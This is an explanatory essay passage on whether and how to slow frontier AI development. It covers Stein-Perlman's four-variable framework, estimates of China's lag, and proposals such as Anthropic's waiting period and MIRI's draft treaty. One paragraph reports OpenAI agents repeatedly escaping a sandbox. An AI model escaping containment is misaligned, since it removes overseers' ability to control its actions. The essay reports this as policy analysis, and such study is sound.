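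Stein-Perlman guesses that the US government "should avoid slowing leading labs much". He favours measures that slow labs only a little, such as safety features in hardware, liability, and reports on training runs and incidents. To slow foreign progress, he also favours export controls, security standards, and limits on publishing research or sharing model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). He would be more willing to slow the leaders if it turned out that foreign labs were further behind than he thought, or that the leaders were less safe relative to others.

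### How far behind is China?

The overall leaders are still a few American companies. The lawsuit names four, while Stein-Perlman named two or three in 2023. But Chinese labs have sometimes led on particular tasks. In mid-2026, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, topped a global ranking for coding by AI agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

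Estimates of how far Chinese models trail the frontier overall vary a lot. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Mozilla report estimated a gap of four months for Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might grow to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

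Other estimates give the performance gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of around 3% by October. These figures are less useful for judging a pause because they don't measure how many months a follower needs to catch up. If the best models are close to the maximum score on a test, a weaker model can score within a few percent of them and still be many months behind.

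CAISI's eight-month figure isn't quite a measure of lead time either. It compares publicly released models, so it leaves out whatever the labs have only in-house. It also measures how long ago American models had similar abilities, which doesn't show how quickly Chinese labs could reach the current frontier.

Even so, the months are good enough for a rough calculation. The table applies the earlier example of a nine-month pause to three of these leads, and to Chinese labs that either continue at full speed or slow to half speed:

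| American lead before the pause | Chinese labs at full speed | Chinese labs at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months (the earlier example) | 3 months left | 7.5 months left |
| 9 months | none left | 4.5 months left |
| 8 months | China ahead by 1 month | 3.5 months left |
| 4 months | China ahead by 5 months | China ahead by half a month |

Whether any of an eight- or nine-month lead would survive a slowdown depends on how fast the followers move. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask what the gap would be if American labs slowed down. They distinguish the abilities Chinese labs develop with their own chips, staff and data from those they get from the United States through means such as chip smuggling, espionage and distillation. They consider distillation especially important because it may contribute a lot and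 is relatively easy to prevent.

If they are right, blocking distillation before a pause would both protect the existing lead and slow its loss during the pause. That supports Stein-Perlman's preference for security measures, and it makes a moderate American slowdown less damaging than the headline estimates suggest. But nobody knows how fast Chinese labs would move without American help, and even at half speed they would erase a four-month lead during a nine-month pause.

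### Are the leading labs safer?

In "Foundations", Stein-Perlman wrote that, as far as he knew, the people in charge of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were "pretty reasonable". That was his impression of a few executives in 2023, so it is weak evidence about their companies now. But for his argument to work, the leading labs only have to be safer than the labs that would replace them.

A lab's behavior once its systems are dangerous matters most. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time after its agents had again escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. The escapes suggest that OpenAI's safeguards are weak, and the pauses suggest some willingness to stop when something goes wrong. But a short pause after an incident is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, and no leading lab has yet had to show that it would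 give one up.

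## Verdicts on particular proposals, and how readers responded

Stein-Perlman wrote *How to think about slowing AI* for a September 2023 EA Forum debate on whether to push for a pause. The post grades seven scenarios as great, good or bad on the four variables it keeps from "Foundations": the time until critical systems, the length of crunch time, the propensity to coordinate, and the safety of the labs that build critical systems. This last variable rises if labs become safer or if unsafe labs fall behind.

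Stein-Perlman assumes that AI safety is hard enough for small changes in these variables to matter a lot. He calls it "vital" to know which scenarios are realistic but doesn't consider that question. So "great" describes the outcome and doesn't imply that people should spend their time trying to bring it about.

The post gives reasons for each grade without saying which variable decides it, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

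| Scenario | Grade | Deciding variable |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform slowing of all dangerous AI | Great | Total time and crunch time |
| All leading labs slow together during crunch time | Great | Crunch time |
| Strong global treaty | Great | Safety of labs |
| Strong US regulation | Good | Safety of labs |
| One leading, safety-conscious lab slows now | Bad | Safety of labs |
| All leading labs slow together now | Bad | Crunch time |
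| US moratorium now | Bad | Crunch time if short, safety of labs if long |

If the leading labs agree to slow together during crunch time, critical systems arrive later, and the whole delay falls in the period when time is most valuable. The current leaders still build those systems, as long as nobody overtakes them. The agreement also reduces racing and may make further agreements easier. None of the four variables gets worse until followers come close to catching up.

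Stein-Perlman's rule for ending such a slowdown is that labs should deploy once waiting longer is as risky as deploying. Suppose the leaders' system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if deployed today, and a follower's system would have a 40% chance. If there is a 5% chance that a follower deploys first during the next month, waiting that month adds about one percentage point of risk (5% of the 20-point difference). The leaders should wait if a month of safety work lowers their own risk by more than that. As followers get closer, waiting adds more risk, and at some point the leaders should deploy.

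The same agreement made in 2023 instead gets a "bad", because the labs would use up their lead early and have less left for crunch time.

Stein-Perlman judges that a US moratorium does badly on nearly every criterion. If it is short, labs catch up afterwards, so it causes only a slight delay and shortens crunch time. More labs reach the frontier, especially outside the United States, and the new leaders are probably less careful. A long moratorium causes more delay, but labs beyond its reach eventually take the lead. He makes an exception for a short moratorium that leads into a strong policy regime.

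In an email that Astral Codex Ten published after the debate, he added that a long moratorium could turn into a short one if the US government noticed China catching up. He also wrote that most of his concern about China was that Western and Chinese labs would find it hard to coordinate near the end, rather than that China had worse values or even that its labs were less safe. He puts more weight on coordination there than in the post, where a main reason for the "bad" verdict is that the new leaders would be less safe.

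### Strong regulation that doesn't slow the leaders much

Stein-Perlman graded strong US regulation "good" a week after guessing that the US government should avoid slowing leading labs much. Whether the two views are consistent depends on the regulation. He had in mind oversight of large training runs through a cap on training compute, tests during training, or both. A lab whose model failed a test would have to stop until it could ensure that the model was safe.

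Tests are compatible with the earlier guess, since they slow a lab only when its model looks dangerous. A ceiling on the size of training runs is much harder to reconcile with that guess, because the leaders have the largest runs and would be stopped first.

The "good" verdict also depends heavily on foreign labs not taking the lead. Stein-Perlman writes that the regulation will probably have done net harm if it slows American labs and labs elsewhere take over the frontier. This could happen if few countries join, or if powerful AI is so far off that outsiders have time to catch up. His guess a week earlier reflects doubt about whether foreign labs would stay behind.

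That reconciles the two statements, but it makes the grade less informative. A long moratorium has the same flaw and gets a "bad". The main difference is how much development each stops, and a regulator whose tests no lab could pass would in effect impose a moratorium. This was a real possibility in 2023, when nobody had good tests.

### Can a partial success lead to a better one?

In an EA Forum discussion in August 2023, Stein-Perlman agreed that most people there would press a magic button to slow dangerous AI. But he thought moderate real-world success was "likely net-negative" if the slowdown wasn't global, ended too early, was easy to evade, or mainly affected the cautious or leading labs. A month later he graded strong US regulation less harshly than this, though it isn't global either.

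One reader replied that a moderate success would show that a strategy works, and people could then scale it up. The reader worried that Stein-Perlman was asking for a perfect strategy or none. Stein-Perlman answered "maybe, depending". He liked early successes that would support global monitoring of compute and tests of large training runs, but feared that most pause-like successes wouldn't lead to measures like these.

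David Manheim, who took part in the debate and had commented on a draft of Stein-Perlman's post, objected to its whole approach. He argued that the scenarios describe end states without saying who does what or how negotiations go, and that in politics the process determines the end state. Stein-Perlman "totally" agreed that thinking about end states is insufficient, but considered it a necessary first step that reveals real disagreements. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but it doesn't justify grading a US moratorium "bad", since that grade depends on what the moratorium leads to.

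Greg Colbourn thought a US moratorium was probably net positive because countries could build a treaty on the precedent, and because the United States was at least a year or two ahead. Stein-Perlman granted that domestic policy can lead to international law and that this "should be a consideration", but he didn't change the grade.

Lifland (2026) gives a more developed version of the argument in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seems determined to race anyway, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

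Some game theory supports this. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, has written an essay on slowing AI for safety's sake, which he calls "capability restraint". He imagines two countries deciding whether to race to build superintelligence. The risk of extinction is 50% if your country gets there first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both hold back. Racing therefore lowers the risk by ten percentage points if the rival is racing, but raises it by forty if the rival is holding back. The race may then be a stag hunt, and a visible pause could change what each country expects of the other. But a pause won't sway a government that doesn't believe in the danger, because that government will race whatever the other does.

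Sending this signal would also put the US lead over China at risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk, has drafted a treaty to prevent it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the United States could pause alone for around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. That would leave very little time to negotiate, and if the talks failed, most of the lead would be gone.

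In his summary for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested starting negotiations now and signing only if enough other countries do. This uses up no lead, but it shows less commitment than a pause. Stein-Perlman's grades don't rule it out, since they concern moratoria and treaties, not negotiations.

### Votes, links and citations

The sequence got modest attention. The table's figures come from the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* and from LessWrong's *Slowing Down AI* as of April 2025.

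| Post | Forum | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace's essay | LessWrong | 551 | 182 |
| "Foundations" | LessWrong | 45 | 11 |
| *Reading list* | LessWrong | 45 | 3 |
| *Cruxes on US lead* | LessWrong | 26 | 3 |
| *How to think about slowing AI* | EA Forum | 74 | 9 |
| Holly Elmore's case for public advocacy | EA Forum | 263 | 58 |
| Nora Belrose's case against a pause | EA Forum | 141 | 167 |
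| Manheim's outline of a pause | EA Forum | 73 | 10 |

Grace's essay has about twelve times as many points as "Foundations". Forum readers knew Stein-Perlman, whose short post on public support for AI regulation had 114 points, so the gap is probably because a long list of considerations is harder to get excited about than an argument for a position. But points measure popularity with forum users, and a reference work can be useful without being popular.

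Ben West, who organised the debate, linked to the sequence in the announcement as a source of relevant work. In his summary, Alexander credits Stein-Perlman with "good points about the technical factors" that make pauses better or worse. Alexander lists these points among the arguments in the comments on Belrose's post, so Stein-Perlman may have had as much effect in those comments as with his own post.

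Alexander combined the points in what he calls the Surgical Pause. Its advocates would pause just before dangerous AI arrives, when researchers have better models to study, and for slightly less time than rivals need to catch up. If China were two years behind, the ideal pause would last just under two years. This proposal reflects Stein-Perlman's views on timing and lead time but leaves out the policies he was most enthusiastic about, such as tests and oversight of large training runs. Those policies are closer to Alexander's Regulatory Pause, in which companies wait until a regulator is ready to monitor frontier models.

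Later signs of the sequence's influence are hard to find. Gloor's 2023 post on compute governance is the most detailed response. Carlsmith covers much of the same ground, including leading labs that "burn" a lead on safety, but he credits Grace for the game theory, and his main text doesn't mention Stein-Perlman. Aaron Scher wrote a post for the 2023 debate and is now first author of MIRI's draft, but that is not evidence that the sequence influenced the draft.

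Direct influence therefore looks small, and nobody can trace it to the slowdown proposals of 2025 and 2026. Shared ideas are weak evidence of influence, because an anonymous researcher at a major lab argued for conditional pauses in the same debate, in a post that got more votes than Stein-Perlman's.

### Three proposals from 2025 and 2026

This part grades newer proposals using Stein-Perlman's four variables. He did not assign the grades, which depend heavily on whether crunch time has begun.

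There is now a serious case that it has, or soon will. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. The term means roughly that a company would choose its automated researchers over the world's best human team working without AI. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, concludes that in many scenarios avoiding catastrophe requires a pause or aggressive slowing within six to twelve months.

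If these forecasts are right, a joint slowdown by the leading labs today would be much closer to the scenario Stein-Perlman called "great" than to the one he called "bad". He also expected alignment research to be much more productive in crunch time, which the forecasts don't establish.

**A waiting period between models.** In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September before the antitrust lawsuit, Amodei wanted to give risk prevention time to keep up. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes principles for legislation. One is a speed limit, under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to help build the next one.

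In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) add the wait to a model of how AI could speed up its own development. In their model, waiting 60 days per generation delays superintelligence by only about four months in total, because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. That is less than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for.

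But these four months would come late, so nearly all of them would lengthen crunch time. If safety researchers could use each new model during the wait, as Anthropic's version allows, they would also have it two or three months before capabilities researchers did, which is a useful kind of differential slowing. The reduction in the American lead looks tolerable. According to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), Amodei puts the lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months, so two to eight months would remain even if Chinese labs kept going at full speed. The proposal deserves a "good", though its benefit would be small. Another of Amodei's principles, which would block models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities, could cause much more delay, depending on where the law set the thresholds.

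The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait before any law requires it, and has delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. In Gould and Bostock's model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the promise "lame" and supposes that six more generations might be enough to reach extremely dangerous AI. Even if all work stopped during each wait, six waits would total only 84 days.

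Stein-Perlman counted one careful lab slowing down alone as a "bad" scenario, because the lab makes itself irrelevant. Anthropic's steps are probably too small to make it irrelevant, though six weeks matters when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues, which may make its work harder for followers to steal.

Amodei would dispute the assumption that rivals will keep going when one lab slows down. He argues that responsible practices spread because recruits tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. If other labs also adopt delays, a unilateral slowdown becomes a joint one. Carlsmith adds that a lab can do some good even if it drops out of the race, by putting more of its resources into safety research and sharing the results.

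**The employees' letter.** In *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement that the antitrust plaintiffs later cited, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to back work with other countries on tools, some technical and some for governance, that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They don't yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

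The letter therefore adds nothing to total time or crunch time by itself, and it doesn't reduce anyone's lead. It could improve coordination, partly because the signatories now know that senior people at rival labs share their concern. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave such common knowledge as a reason for signing. In Stein-Perlman's framework, the letter helps prepare for a joint slowdown in crunch time, but its value depends on whether anyone uses the tools. If they made a one-year slowdown possible and there was a one-in-five chance that governments and labs would go through with it, the expected gain would be a little over two months. If Jurkovic is right about the deadline, the tools would also have to be ready very soon.

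**MIRI's draft agreement.** Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. It would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 top-end AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. The ceiling in Stein-Perlman's 2023 draft started at 10^26 FLOP and doubled every year, so by 2025 it would have been 400 times higher than MIRI's. MIRI's ceiling is very low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because better algorithms keep increasing what a given amount of compute can achieve.

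This proposal works out the "strong global treaty" in detail, including the verification on which Stein-Perlman's verdict of "great" depends. It also partly answers Manheim's objection, with immediate steps for different actors and a staged path to the full agreement. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist yet and that the agreement would give up the American lead. If the agreement collapsed, more labs in more countries would be near the frontier, which is the downside Stein-Perlman identified.

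Carlsmith raises two difficulties that the four variables don't make clear. Governments can find data centres much more easily than secret research on algorithms. He also cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. MIRI's research restrictions are meant to prevent this, but Carlsmith thinks compliance would be hard to verify. He expects a compute-based agreement to hold for a few years, perhaps longer, but doubts it could last for decades.

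The other difficulty is how to resume development. A domestic regulator can examine a lab's secrets and approve its next model without telling competitors. An international body would include people from rival countries, and neither government would trust them with its most valuable algorithms. The parties could avoid this by stopping development without any procedure for approving new systems, but Carlsmith considers that a significant policy problem. He expects the restrictions to fail eventually and thinks researchers should use the time before then to learn how to make the next systems safe.
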